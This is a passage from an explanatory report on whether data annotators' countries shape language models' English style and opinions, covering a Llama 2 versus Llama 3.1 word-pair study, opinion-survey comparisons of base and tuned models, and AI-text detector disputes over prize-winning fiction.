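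A researcher could check how much the 0.0049 varies by generating the answers twenty times, or by repeatedly recalculating the distances from random selections of the questions. This would be cheap, since generating all the answers took about two hours on one rented computer and Chooi has published the code.

Collecting more answers would measure the difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 more precisely, but with only one pair of models, it wouldn't show why they differ. The models also differ in size. The Llama 2 model has 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) and the Llama 3.1 model has 8 billion. Chooi notes that the 7-billion version of Llama 2 might have been a fairer match.

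### Contractions

To find out which word pairs produced the result, Chooi scored each pair by multiplying two numbers. The first is how much more common the pair is in the Nigerian texts than in the American ones. The second is how much more the pair's frequency rose with tuning in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1. A pair scores highly if both numbers are large and have the same sign, so there is one list for positive numbers and another for negative ones.

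The first list has pairs that are relatively Nigerian and that tuning favoured in Llama 2. Its top ten include "it is", "is not", "should be" and "such as". The second list has pairs that are relatively American and that tuning favoured in Llama 3.1, including "it's a", "it's not", "do you" and "trying to". The first list has no contractions, though a less formal writer might have contracted "it is" and "is not".

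Chooi connects this with research on English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school and formal English is a sign of education. Some Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. An annotator with this background might mark down an answer full of "it's" and "don't". A regional dislike of contractions is also more plausible than a regional liking for one rare verb. Annotators would have seen contractions in a large share of the answers they judged, so a reward model would have had many examples to learn from.

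The evidence that Nigerians avoid contractions is mixed, however. Chooi cites a survey at a Nigerian college in which 87% of students used them in writing, but argues that the survey's existence implies a strong stigma, and adds that most of the students who used contractions said contractions affected their fluency. This isn't very convincing, because online annotators are probably young and educated, like the students, and how the students write seems a better guide to the annotators' taste than the existence of a survey.

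Chooi also considers the objection that tuning makes all models more formal. He replies that both models should then have moved away from contractions, whereas Llama 3.1 moved towards them. But the score only compares the two models' changes, so it can't show whether Llama 3.1 came to use more contractions. If "it's a" had fallen from 10 to 2 uses per 10,000 pairs in Llama 2, and from 10 to 8 in Llama 3.1, it would still have appeared on the American list, although both models had become more formal. The number of contractions in each model's answers would settle the point, but Chooi doesn't publish it.

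*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), a later study, gives the objection some support. It tested whether models adapt to people who write in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Direct preference optimization made models match the user's spelling and informal style less in all four model families that the researchers rechecked. This suggests that feedback training commonly makes models write less informally. Matching a user's style less isn't quite the same as avoiding contractions, since a model could stop copying a user's slang and still write "it's" to everyone.

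### "Delve" in the Llama models' answers

Chooi also counted pairs containing "delve" in the four models' answers:

| Model | Pairs with "delve" | All pairs | Per million pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 1 | 256,597 | 3.9 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 7 | 223,695 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 2 | 243,634 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 12 | 243,718 | 49.2 |

Tuning made "delve" eight times as common in Llama 2 and six times as common in Llama 3.1. The counts are too small to credit Nigerian annotators with the larger increase in Llama 2, as Chooi acknowledges despite finding that explanation tempting. Each use of the word normally appears in two pairs, so one more "delve" from the Llama 2 base model would have cut the increase from eightfold to less than threefold.

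Comparing the two tuned models directly is at least as natural, and it points the other way. Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian annotators, used "delve" about six times, while Llama 2 used it about four times. That difference could easily be chance as well. Still, tuning seems to have raised the word's frequency in both models, and nothing here suggests that the increase depended on Nigerian annotators.

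### Who labelled the data for Llama 2

The study's comparison depends on Nigerians having helped tune Llama 2. Chooi infers that they did from Nigerians' access to Remotasks and from Meta's later investment in Scale AI, the major annotation supplier that owns Remotasks. Chooi chose Nigeria because of the public argument about "delve", not because of records of who had worked for Meta. The study cites *Whose AI Dream?* as evidence that a Nigerian annotator community exists, but the annotators in that research were Indian.

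Meta's own paper, *Llama 2* (2023), refers to several annotation platforms and vendors, but its description of their work doesn't include their names or countries. In Chooi's favour, Meta noticed that data from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality, so it evidently mattered who did the work. But Meta was writing about performance, not varieties of English.

The clearest link between Scale AI and Llama is for Llama 3.1, but this comparison needs one for Llama 2. Scale announced that it was a launch partner for Llama 3.1 and said it had supplied a large amount of data for both the demonstration and the feedback stages. No similar announcement is known for Llama 2. Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), published about seven weeks after Llama 2's release, says that contractors around the world supported the company's RLHF work. It also says that Scale set up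 Remotasks as a separate platform to protect customers' confidentiality, which helps explain why evidence of a link to Llama 2 is hard to find. *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* reports that Meta also used Mercor and Surge as suppliers, but not whether it did so as early as 2023.

Many other people's judgments would also have diluted the influence of Nigerian annotators. *Llama 2* lists about 2.9 million comparisons available for training its reward models, and Meta's own annotators made about 1.4 million of them. More than a million came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and others came from datasets released by OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta trained its reward model for helpfulness on all of its own helpfulness comparisons and a sample of the rest.

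Meta screened its annotators with four tests. The first covered grammar, reading and writing style, and another required candidates to agree with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Reviewers then checked the annotations and could edit a text to improve its "structure, cohesiveness and style". Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations, and, as with OpenAI's screening, these steps would have affected them much more than the preference labels.

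The "after" model may not be free of Nigerian influence either. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained each new reward model on all the preference data it had at the time, which could have included any labels that Nigerians made in 2023. Meta used mainly recent batches for the final DPO step, which would have limited the effect of those labels. Any remaining influence would make the two models more alike, so it can't explain the difference Chooi found, but it could make the comparison understate a real effect.

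### What else Meta changed

Chooi acknowledges that Meta may have changed other parts of its training between the two models, and mentions the selection of demonstrations. Meta's papers show that it changed a good deal more than that:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text for the base model | About 2 trillion tokens, up to September 2022 | About 15 trillion tokens, up to the end of 2023 |
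| Feedback training | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
| Choices the annotator found close | Kept, with a smaller required difference in reward | Discarded |
| Answers for the model to imitate | Public datasets, then annotators' demonstrations | Mostly written by models |
| Annotators' editing of preferred answers | None described | Used for some prompts |

As the dates in the first row show, the text used to train Llama 2's base model predates ChatGPT, but Llama 3.1's base model could have picked up "delve" from a year of web pages written partly with ChatGPT. The two base models have nearly identical distances, which suggests that those pages didn't change the general style much, but the distances wouldn't reveal a few extra uses of one rare verb.

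Meta's handling of close choices could explain Chooi's result even if the annotators stayed the same. Suppose an annotator finds two answers almost equally good and picks the one without contractions. Meta still used that choice to train Llama 2. For Llama 3.1, it discarded pairs in which the annotator thought the preferred answer only slightly or marginally better, so annotators with a mild preference for formality would have had less effect on the model's style. Editing has the opposite effect, because annotators who rewrite an answer put some of their own English into the training data, and only Llama 3.1 is known to have had this step.

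Meta also adjusted the model's tone on purpose. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the data in early rounds of tuning had too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies, so Meta removed or rebalanced them. In later rounds, it gave the model instructions about tone and style when generating answers to train on in the next round. Meta doesn't say that it asked for contractions, but trying to make an assistant less stiff could easily lead to more of them.

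Llama 2's stiffness may have come from safety training. Meta's examples of its cautious answers are full of phrases such as "It is important to" and "It is not appropriate", which contain two of the word pairs on Chooi's Nigerian list, "it is" and "is not". One helpful answer, explaining how a Ponzi scheme works, ends with a warning that begins "It is important to note". Other examples use contractions, as in "It's important to remember" and "I can't satisfy your request, I'm just an AI". Refusals were also very rare on ordinary questions, at about 0.05% even with the most safety data. But warnings attached to otherwise normal answers could have been much more common. A researcher could check whether they explain the stiffness by deleting them from Llama 2's answers and measuring the distances again.

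### Further tests

No one appears to have published a replication. In the closest later work, *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) studied a different question. They had five models process 1,490 texts in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English, under three kinds of instruction, and measured how far the models removed features particular to those varieties, which they call "Cultural Ghosting". Their results don't contradict Chooi's, because a model could delete a conspicuously Nigerian phrase and still avoid "it's", as a Nigerian teacher might. They do suggest that any Nigerian influence on assistants is more likely to show in formality than in recognisably Nigerian wording.

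Chooi proposes repeating the analysis with Kenyan and Philippine English. Remotasks left Kenya at the same time as Nigeria but stayed in the Philippines. If annotators caused the difference, tuned Llama 2 should be relatively close to Kenyan English and Llama 3.1 should not, while Philippine English should show no such change. The Kenyan test has a slightly firmer basis than the Nigerian study because Musau reported that Remotasks offered Kenyans "AI model training".

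But a positive result for Kenya alone wouldn't prove much. Kenyans and Nigerians both learn a formal, British-derived English at school, so a model that became more formal for any reason might move closer to both. The Philippine comparison is more useful, as is the one Chooi suggests with New Zealand, which probably supplied very few annotators. The New Zealand, Nigerian and Philippine texts all come from the International Corpus of English, so they should match in type. If Llama 2 were also relatively close to New Zealand English, the cause would probably be the kind of writing in these collections rather than Nigerian annotators.

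Llama 3, which Chooi left out, could also help separate the effect of the annotators from that of Meta's new tuning methods. Meta released it six weeks after the closure, so most of its preference labels probably date from when Nigerians still had access, but its tuning methods were probably much closer to those of Llama 3.1. Tuned Llama 3 should resemble Llama 2 if annotators made the difference, and Llama 3.1 if the new methods did. It also comes in the same 8-billion-parameter size as the Llama 3.1 model in the study.

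The cleanest test is still to train identical copies of one base model on the same kinds of demonstrations and preference labels, with each copy's data coming from a different English-speaking country. Chooi leaves this to future researchers with larger budgets.

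## Surveys of model opinions: whose values do trained models express?

Annotators could pass on their values as well as their English. If people in Manila or Nairobi ranked an assistant's answers about divorce, religion or the duties of children, tuning might have moved the model towards Filipino or Kenyan opinion. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's answers with polls that put the same questions to thousands of people in many countries. Most studies find that tuned models resemble Americans more than people in poorer countries, but hardly any cover a model whose annotators anyone can identify.

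### Putting a survey to a model

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Most come from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, and the rest from the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, politics and family in many countries. The researchers compared the probability an Anthropic model assigned to each answer with the share of people in each country who chose it. Their similarity score for each country is the average over all the questions of 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, the measure Chooi used on word pairs.

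One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If those were the only two answers, the model's similarity would be about 0.55 to Americans and 0.22 to Russians. The model is closer to Americans, even though it almost never gives an answer that two in five of them chose. A "US lean" in these studies means only that a model's answers are further from those of people in other countries.

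Overall, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring the answers closer to those of Russians, although *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) later found that the language of a prompt can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. When told to answer as a Russian would, the model changed its answers, but sometimes gave a caricature of Russian opinion. For example, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, while about 31% of Russians did.

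This model's US lean could come from its annotators' values or from the text it was first trained on. The annotators were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census, and the text was mostly English. Durmus and colleagues suggest that both contributed. But when they varied the amount of feedback training, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. If the annotators had caused the lean, more of their feedback should have strengthened it. The result is therefore evidence against that explanation, though the researchers report it only in a footnote, without figures.

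### OpenAI's models and American opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, using 1,498 questions from Pew polls. Their score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and it takes account of how far apart two answers are on a scale. These are some of the scores for an OpenAI base model and a later tuned one:

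| Group of Americans | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched all four groups less well than the base model, but the drop was smaller for liberals and people with high incomes. In general, base models were closest to moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. AI21's tuned model behaved much like a base model, so tuning doesn't always cause this shift. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes Rozado's similar finding that tuned models leaned left on political tests while their base versions were fairly neutral.

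Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups whose opinions OpenAI's tuned models matched best resemble the InstructGPT annotators, who were mostly young graduates. Hardly any of those annotators were over 65, and the models represented older people's opinions poorly. The researchers caution that this does not establish that the annotators influenced the models, because OpenAI has not disclosed who worked on its commercial models.

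A more basic problem with the comparison is that everyone in the Pew polls lived in the United States, while only three of the 18 InstructGPT annotators who gave a nationality were American. Comparing a model's answers with the polls can show that it agrees with graduates but not whether it agrees with Filipinos. The findings on religion also don't fit the annotators' nationalities well. The tuned models were closer to Americans with no religion than to Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists, although four of the 18 annotators came from Bangladesh, which is mostly Muslim. Those four may not have been religious, but the models' opinions still match the annotators' age and education better than their country.

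Tuning also made the answers much more one-sided. The tuned model in the table usually gave a single option a probability above 99%, including approval of Joe Biden. This can change which country a model appears to resemble, even if its most likely answers stay the same. Suppose 70% of Americans and 40% of Nigerians agree with a statement. A base model that agrees 55% of the time is 15 points from both. If tuning raises its agreement to 99%, the model is 29 points from Americans and 59 from Nigerians. It now appears closer to Americans only because it became more certain of an answer it already favoured.

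### Comparing base and tuned models across countries

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) is the most direct comparison of base and tuned models on national opinion. It covers nine models: the base models Llama 2 and Mistral, three versions trained only on demonstrations, and four fully tuned chat models. It uses the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people had answered in all seven of these countries: the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia.

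The results below show, in percentage points, how much more similar Llama 2 was to Americans than to people in each of three other countries. A negative figure means the model was closer to people in the other country.

| Compared with | Llama 2, base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other families followed a similar pattern. Every model agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before tuning, and more with Americans afterwards. Agreement with Germans and Australians didn't change significantly relative to agreement with Americans.

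Only one of the four chat models, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human preference labels. The other three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr) learned from preference labels that GPT-4 made. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether annotators caused this shift. If anything, it shows that a model can move towards American opinion without any person ranking its answers. GPT-4 may have passed on the preferences of its own annotators, but nobody outside OpenAI could separate those from everything else GPT-4 had learned.

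Llama 2 Chat is hard to interpret too. Meta has not said where its annotators lived, and it didn't release the version trained only on demonstrations, so the shift could have come from either stage of training. Chooi's theory is that Nigerian annotators made the style of a larger Llama 2 model relatively Nigerian, but in Ryan and colleagues' test, the smaller model's opinions moved six points away from Nigerian ones. These could both be true, because annotators judge contractions far more often than they judge opinions on religion or the family. But anyone who thinks Nigerian annotators shaped Llama 2 still has to explain why they influenced its style and not its opinions.

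The seven countries were also poorly suited to detecting annotators' influence, though the study didn't set out to do that. They don't include India, Kenya, the Philippines or Bangladesh, and the last two supplied many of OpenAI's early annotators.

### Understanding different varieties of English

Ryan and colleagues also tested how well the models understood speakers from the United States, India and Nigeria. They used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying certain forbidden words, and the other guesses it. The models read each transcript up to just before the correct guess and had to supply the word.

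The base models did badly with all three groups. Llama was right about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%, with a gap of only about one percentage point between varieties of English. Tuning improved accuracy for all three groups, but most for Americans, and the gap grew to as much as 17.1 points. When OpenChat's developers trained Mistral on demonstrations, for example, its accuracy rose by 36 points for American speakers, 28 for Nigerians and 20 for Indians. The later preference training had much less effect.

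This test measures comprehension, so a model could do well on it without sharing anyone's values. The models tested also learned little or nothing from annotators' rankings. But the results show that training on mostly English demonstrations can favour American speakers without the developer intending it.

### A reward model's opinions of countries

In the same study, Ryan and colleagues collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", and used Starling's reward model to score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, the model scored the United States above every other country except Morocco. Among the countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, the model's ranking closely matched Americans' own, with a correlation of 0.93.

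The assistant trained with this reward model ranked countries much more like Mistral, its base model, than like the reward model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these seldom came up during feedback training, so the reward model had few chances to affect how the assistant answered them. The same could happen with annotators' values. Even if a reward model learned what Kenyans think about marriage, the assistant might not pick it up unless its training prompts raised the subject.

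### When a model acquires its values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' opinions during tuning. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on demonstrations and then on preference labels. During this training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed.

Demonstrations had a large effect early in training. The WildChat set consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The Alpaca set made the same model more supportive of immigration but barely changed how often it was neutral. In both sets, another model had written the answers. The Llama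 model's opinions therefore depended on which demonstrations it had seen.

Preference training usually changed opinions less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express almost the same values, so choosing between them teaches a model little about values. Even so, one training method made supportive answers about climate change 27 points more likely with a standard dataset. When they made pairs that deliberately differed in values, preference training could change a model's opinions.

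Annotators can express a value through their rankings only if the model gives them answers that differ on it. If both answers to a question about abortion carefully set out each side, a Catholic in Manila and an atheist in Stockholm may well prefer the same one. This is a serious problem for the idea that annotators pass on regional values through their rankings.

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, also found that the demonstration stage mattered most, though the test was different. Models had to impersonate real people who had taken part in the World Values Survey in 12 countries, working from short descriptions of them. Ziaei measured whether the imitated people disagreed with one another as much as the real ones had. A score of 1 means the same spread of answers, and a lower score means the model made people too alike:

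| Training stage | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After demonstrations | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The seven other countries included Nigeria, Kenya and Bangladesh. The base model scored similarly for both groups, and the gap appeared after training on demonstrations. These scores suggest that tuning leaves models with a cruder picture of people outside the West, but they don't show which country's opinions the model expresses by default.

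Developers may not want their models to reproduce local opinion. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, people in Kenya gave an average answer of 3.4 and people in Nigeria 2.2. GPT-4o answered "never justifiable" for everyone it impersonated. If a Kenyan annotator's rankings had pushed an assistant towards the Kenyan average, the developer would surely have corrected this as a fault.

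Tuning pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh a person's own preferences against the norms of their culture. Tuning shifted Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards the person's preferences, but shifted DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms.

### Newer models and models made in China

Models from Chinese companies are a useful test because their developers, and probably most of their annotators, are not American. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in both countries. The models answered a questionnaire about moral values and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable.

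All 20 models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on the moral questionnaire. So did every model that answered enough World Values Survey questions to be compared on that survey. The lean toward Americans was only about a tenth smaller for Chinese-made models on the World Values Survey, with no detectable difference on the moral questionnaire. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean only slightly. Part of the lean on the moral questionnaire may come from how it was measured, since even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But the lean was significantly larger for every model than for those averages.

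On international politics, the developer's country seems to matter more. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave models invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. They tested a base and a tuned model from each of seven companies. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. Tuning moved all three Western companies' models against China and three of the four Chinese companies' models in its favour. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from neutral to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1.

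The pattern is less certain than the paper's title suggests. If each model were equally likely to move towards its developer's side or away from it, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur by chance about one time in eight. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent attribute the bias to humans, but their comparison can't show which ones. Annotators might have caused it, but so might the employees who chose the training data or wrote the rules about sensitive subjects.

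Both studies tested versions of Qwen 2.5, which gave American-looking answers about private morality and strongly pro-Chinese answers about foreign affairs. A likely explanation is that its Chinese developer takes much more care over answers about China than over answers about divorce. Where the developer doesn't intervene, the model may keep the values it learned from its original training text or from other models' answers.

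Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested how reliable such surveys are. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Chinese models, ten questions and used the answers to place them on a well-known map of national values. One axis runs from concern with survival to concern with self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. Two models refused too many questions to be placed. The other ten fell in the self-expressive half, which is consistent with earlier findings that models lean toward Western values.

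Their exact positions were much less reliable. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. In 42% of the combinations of model and question, the variation from wording and chance was larger than the differences between models. The broad Western lean therefore looks real, but researchers should repeat a comparison with several wordings before they draw conclusions from a shift of a few points.

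The gap also appears in the advice models give. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries and compared their advice with local answers to the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The difference was largest for Nigeria (1.85), followed by India (0.82). For Japan, the advice was less individualist than local opinion.

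If Nigerian or Indian annotators had passed on their countries' typical values, we would expect the gap to be small there. But annotators are often young graduates, who may be more individualist than other people in their countries, so a model could match the annotators and still be far from the national average.

### Why models might lean American when annotators live elsewhere

In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) describe a model's position as building up in layers, from the original training text through tuning to the conversation itself. This is a helpful way to think about the US lean, because annotators are only one of several possible sources.

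The lean may come from the text the models were first trained on, since much of it is in English and a good deal of it is American. That would explain why Chinese models share the lean. But base models show little sign of it. Llama 2's base model was slightly closer to Nigerians than to Americans, and most of Bladon and Bent's base models were near neutral. Base models are bad at answering questions, though, as the word-guessing game showed. A model that spreads its guesses over all the options will look neutral whatever it has learned, so tuning may only reveal a lean that was already there. Bladon and Bent accept that they can't rule this out.

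Written guidelines could have the same effect wherever the annotators live. If an American company tells its annotators what counts as a harmful or balanced answer, people in Nairobi and Ohio will apply the same American standard. Guidelines have limits, though. Anthropic trained the model in Durmus and colleagues' study with principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still leaned American.

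Developers may also choose annotators abroad who already think like their own staff, as OpenAI did when it tested candidates for agreement with its researchers. Even a fairly ordinary test could leave a team unrepresentative of its country. Suppose 30% of candidates in a country share the researchers' outlook, and 60% of those candidates pass, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 72% of the people hired will share that outlook.

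Annotators may label as if they shared the client's outlook even when they don't. Annotators in Venezuela and India learned to give the answer the client wanted, even when they disagreed with it. Someone ranking answers for an American company might choose the one they think an American would prefer. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens with preference labels. If it is common, the labels reflect what annotators abroad believe about Americans, and models trained on them could express a stereotyped version of American values.

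Some of the judgments may not come from paid annotators. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to choose between, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that OpenAI uses these choices to train reward models. Other models also supply judgments, such as the GPT-4 labels in Ryan and colleagues' study. Either source could make a model more American without any change in where its annotators live.

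### Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Existing surveys can't separate these explanations because they start with finished models. Each explanation does make a different prediction, however, and researchers could test most of them by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Test | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' own values | Tune copies of one base model on labels from different countries, with the same guidelines and no selection by agreement | Each copy moves towards the country that labelled its data |
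| Original text | Give the same tuning to base models trained on text from different countries | The lean follows the text |
| Written guidelines | Keep the same annotators and rewrite the guidelines | The lean changes, mainly on subjects the guidelines cover |
| Selection by agreement | Give an opinion survey to everyone who applies | Those hired answer more like the developer's staff than those rejected |
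| Guessing what the client wants | Tell randomly chosen annotators that the client is American and the rest that it is Indian | The two groups choose different answers |
| More one-sided answers | Compare only the favourite answer of the base and tuned models | The favourites stay the same, although the similarity scores change |

The last test is the easiest, because researchers could run it on data they already have. The tests of selection and guessing would also be fairly easy, since they require surveying people rather than training models. But they would need answer pairs that clearly differ in values, and the pairs in standard datasets differ little in this way.

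Training copies of a model on labels from different countries would cost more, and suitable public data is scarce. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open set of human preference labels, is unusual in reporting where its annotators live. But Kenya and Nigeria each account for only 0.6% of the annotators for its multilingual part and don't appear in the general part. The Philippines accounts for 3.2% of the general part's annotators and India for 2.8%, compared with 10.8% for Canada. A researcher studying how Nigerian or Kenyan preferences affect a model would have to collect new labels.

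## Writers mistaken for AI, and the errors of AI-text detectors

Few of the people who connect ChatGPT's English with Kenya or Nigeria have counted words or compared models. More often, they have noticed that someone from one of those countries writes rather like ChatGPT. Tests of AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text, are also relevant. If detectors often mistook Kenyan essays for ChatGPT's, that would suggest the two are somewhat alike.

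### A Kenyan education in formal English

In a December 2025 essay, the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang said he had worked for days on a proposal and was then asked to rewrite it "with a more human touch" because it sounded a little like ChatGPT. Olang agrees that his writing resembles ChatGPT's. He writes balanced sentences and likes linking phrases, and he says that "furthermore", points in groups of three and "not only X, but also Y" are normal in Kenyan classrooms and offices.

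He traces these habits to the English composition paper in the Kenya Certificate of Primary Education (KCPE), which helped decide where a child could go to secondary school. Pupils had 40 minutes, and teachers marked the essays out of 40. A good essay began with a proverb or a strong statement and came back to it at the end. Pupils memorised lists of "wow words" and had their characters stride purposefully instead of walk. Teachers also read out the best essays from earlier years, which Olang calls the class's "training data".

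Olang thinks this style comes from the English of colonial administrators, missionaries and headmasters, which Kenya kept after independence as a sign of education. He thinks ChatGPT acquired a similar style separately, by learning from books, academic papers, encyclopaedias and legal documents. He never mentions annotators. His essay therefore supports the shared-source explanation, although his claim that ChatGPT "writes like me" could easily suggest the opposite.

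His explanation is incomplete. Formal books explain why an assistant can write like a KCPE candidate, but not why it does so by default. Its default style depends on tuning, where annotators in almost any country could have introduced the preference for formal prose.

Nigerians made a similar point in the 2024 argument about "delve", when some remembered the word from school. But another Nigerian writer, Damilola Ayeni, describes a different experience with detectors in *AI Writes. I Bleed* (2025). After reading a writer's complaint that a detector had rated his original work 60% AI, Ayeni tested some of his own pieces from before AI. ZeroGPT, which he considers one of the detectors most prone to flag text as AI, rated his pieces 100% human. It gave the same result for the abstract and introduction of a research paper, and for clumsy passages he wrote while still learning. Ayeni suggests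 that detectors flag lifeless prose. His few texts can't establish that, but they do show that a Nigerian can write formal English without ZeroGPT flagging it.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Caribbean section of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize with "The Serpent in the Grove", which the magazine Granta published online. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor, wrote on Bluesky that the story looked entirely AI-generated. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* reports that the accusations seemed to rest largely on style, such as the story's many dashes (about 28 in 3,385 words) and its frequent descriptions of things as "not this, but that".

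Detectors gave conflicting results for the story. Pangram, a commercial detector, classed it as AI-generated, and The Independent got the same result when it repeated the test. Pangram's analysis cited the phrase "damp earth, woodsmoke and the sour tang of fermenting cocoa" as a common AI pattern because it lists three things. Listing things in threes is one of the habits Olang learned at school. Another detector, QuillBot, put the likelihood of AI authorship at zero. Granta also asked Claude, but Claude is a general assistant, so its opinion adds little. It answered that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", though Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, acknowledged that it also pointed to passages that didn't fit this conclusion.

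Nazir said that he had written the story, that detectors wrongly flag polished prose, and that he dictates his work because of health problems. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, then spent a month investigating. It interviewed all five regional winners, including Sharon Aruparayil of India, and examined notes, drafts and time-stamped documents. It chose not to use detectors because of concerns about consent and ownership. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, its director-general, Razmi Farook, wrote that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June, and Granta stopped publishing the winners.

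The Foundation's finding deserves more weight than a detector's score because the Foundation had evidence of how the stories developed. But its statement doesn't reproduce the drafts, so outsiders can't check them. Nobody has publicly established that Nazir used AI. If he didn't, his case shows that a writer can sound like an AI assistant without coming from a country known for annotation, since Trinidad doesn't appear in published accounts of where annotators live.

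Some critics thought the judges had rewarded a postcolonial formula that a model could easily copy. In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, Kejera (2026), who was shortlisted in 2020, tested this by rereading every winning story since 2012. Kejera found that many stories shared techniques, such as fragmented storytelling, but could hardly be called formulaic.

A similar dispute began in October 2026, when Vauhini Vara wrote in The Atlantic that the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing seemed to be AI-generated. Pangram had classed all of "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza, as AI-generated except an excerpt from someone else's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI and told Mutsaka (2026), in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI to write his story*, that the technology was biased against Africans. In the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using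 AI to write award-winning story* (2026), the Nigerian publisher Modupe Daramola said such allegations were targeting Black and African writers. The Caine Prize confirmed the award on 11 November, after a review found no evidence that AI had produced the story. An independent investigator had analysed the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts.

In both disputes, people informally tested whether Pangram generally mistakes African or Caribbean fiction for AI, and it apparently doesn't. Someone ran every Commonwealth winner since 2012 through Pangram, and it flagged stories by only three of about 75 writers, given five regional winners a year. Vara said Pangram rated every earlier Caine Prize winner she tested as fully human, as well as a story Kundizeza published in 2021.

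The accusations against the three Commonwealth writers are harder to assess. If all three worked without AI, Pangram was wrong about 4% of the stories, more than a hundred times the 0.032% error rate it reports for English by non-native speakers. Either some of the stories involved AI or the company's figure doesn't hold for this kind of fiction. Prize-winning fiction also differs greatly from the exam essays and business proposals Olang describes, so these results don't show how Pangram would treat those.

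### How often detectors are wrong

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model and flag very predictable text as possibly AI-written. Others learn from examples of human and AI writing.

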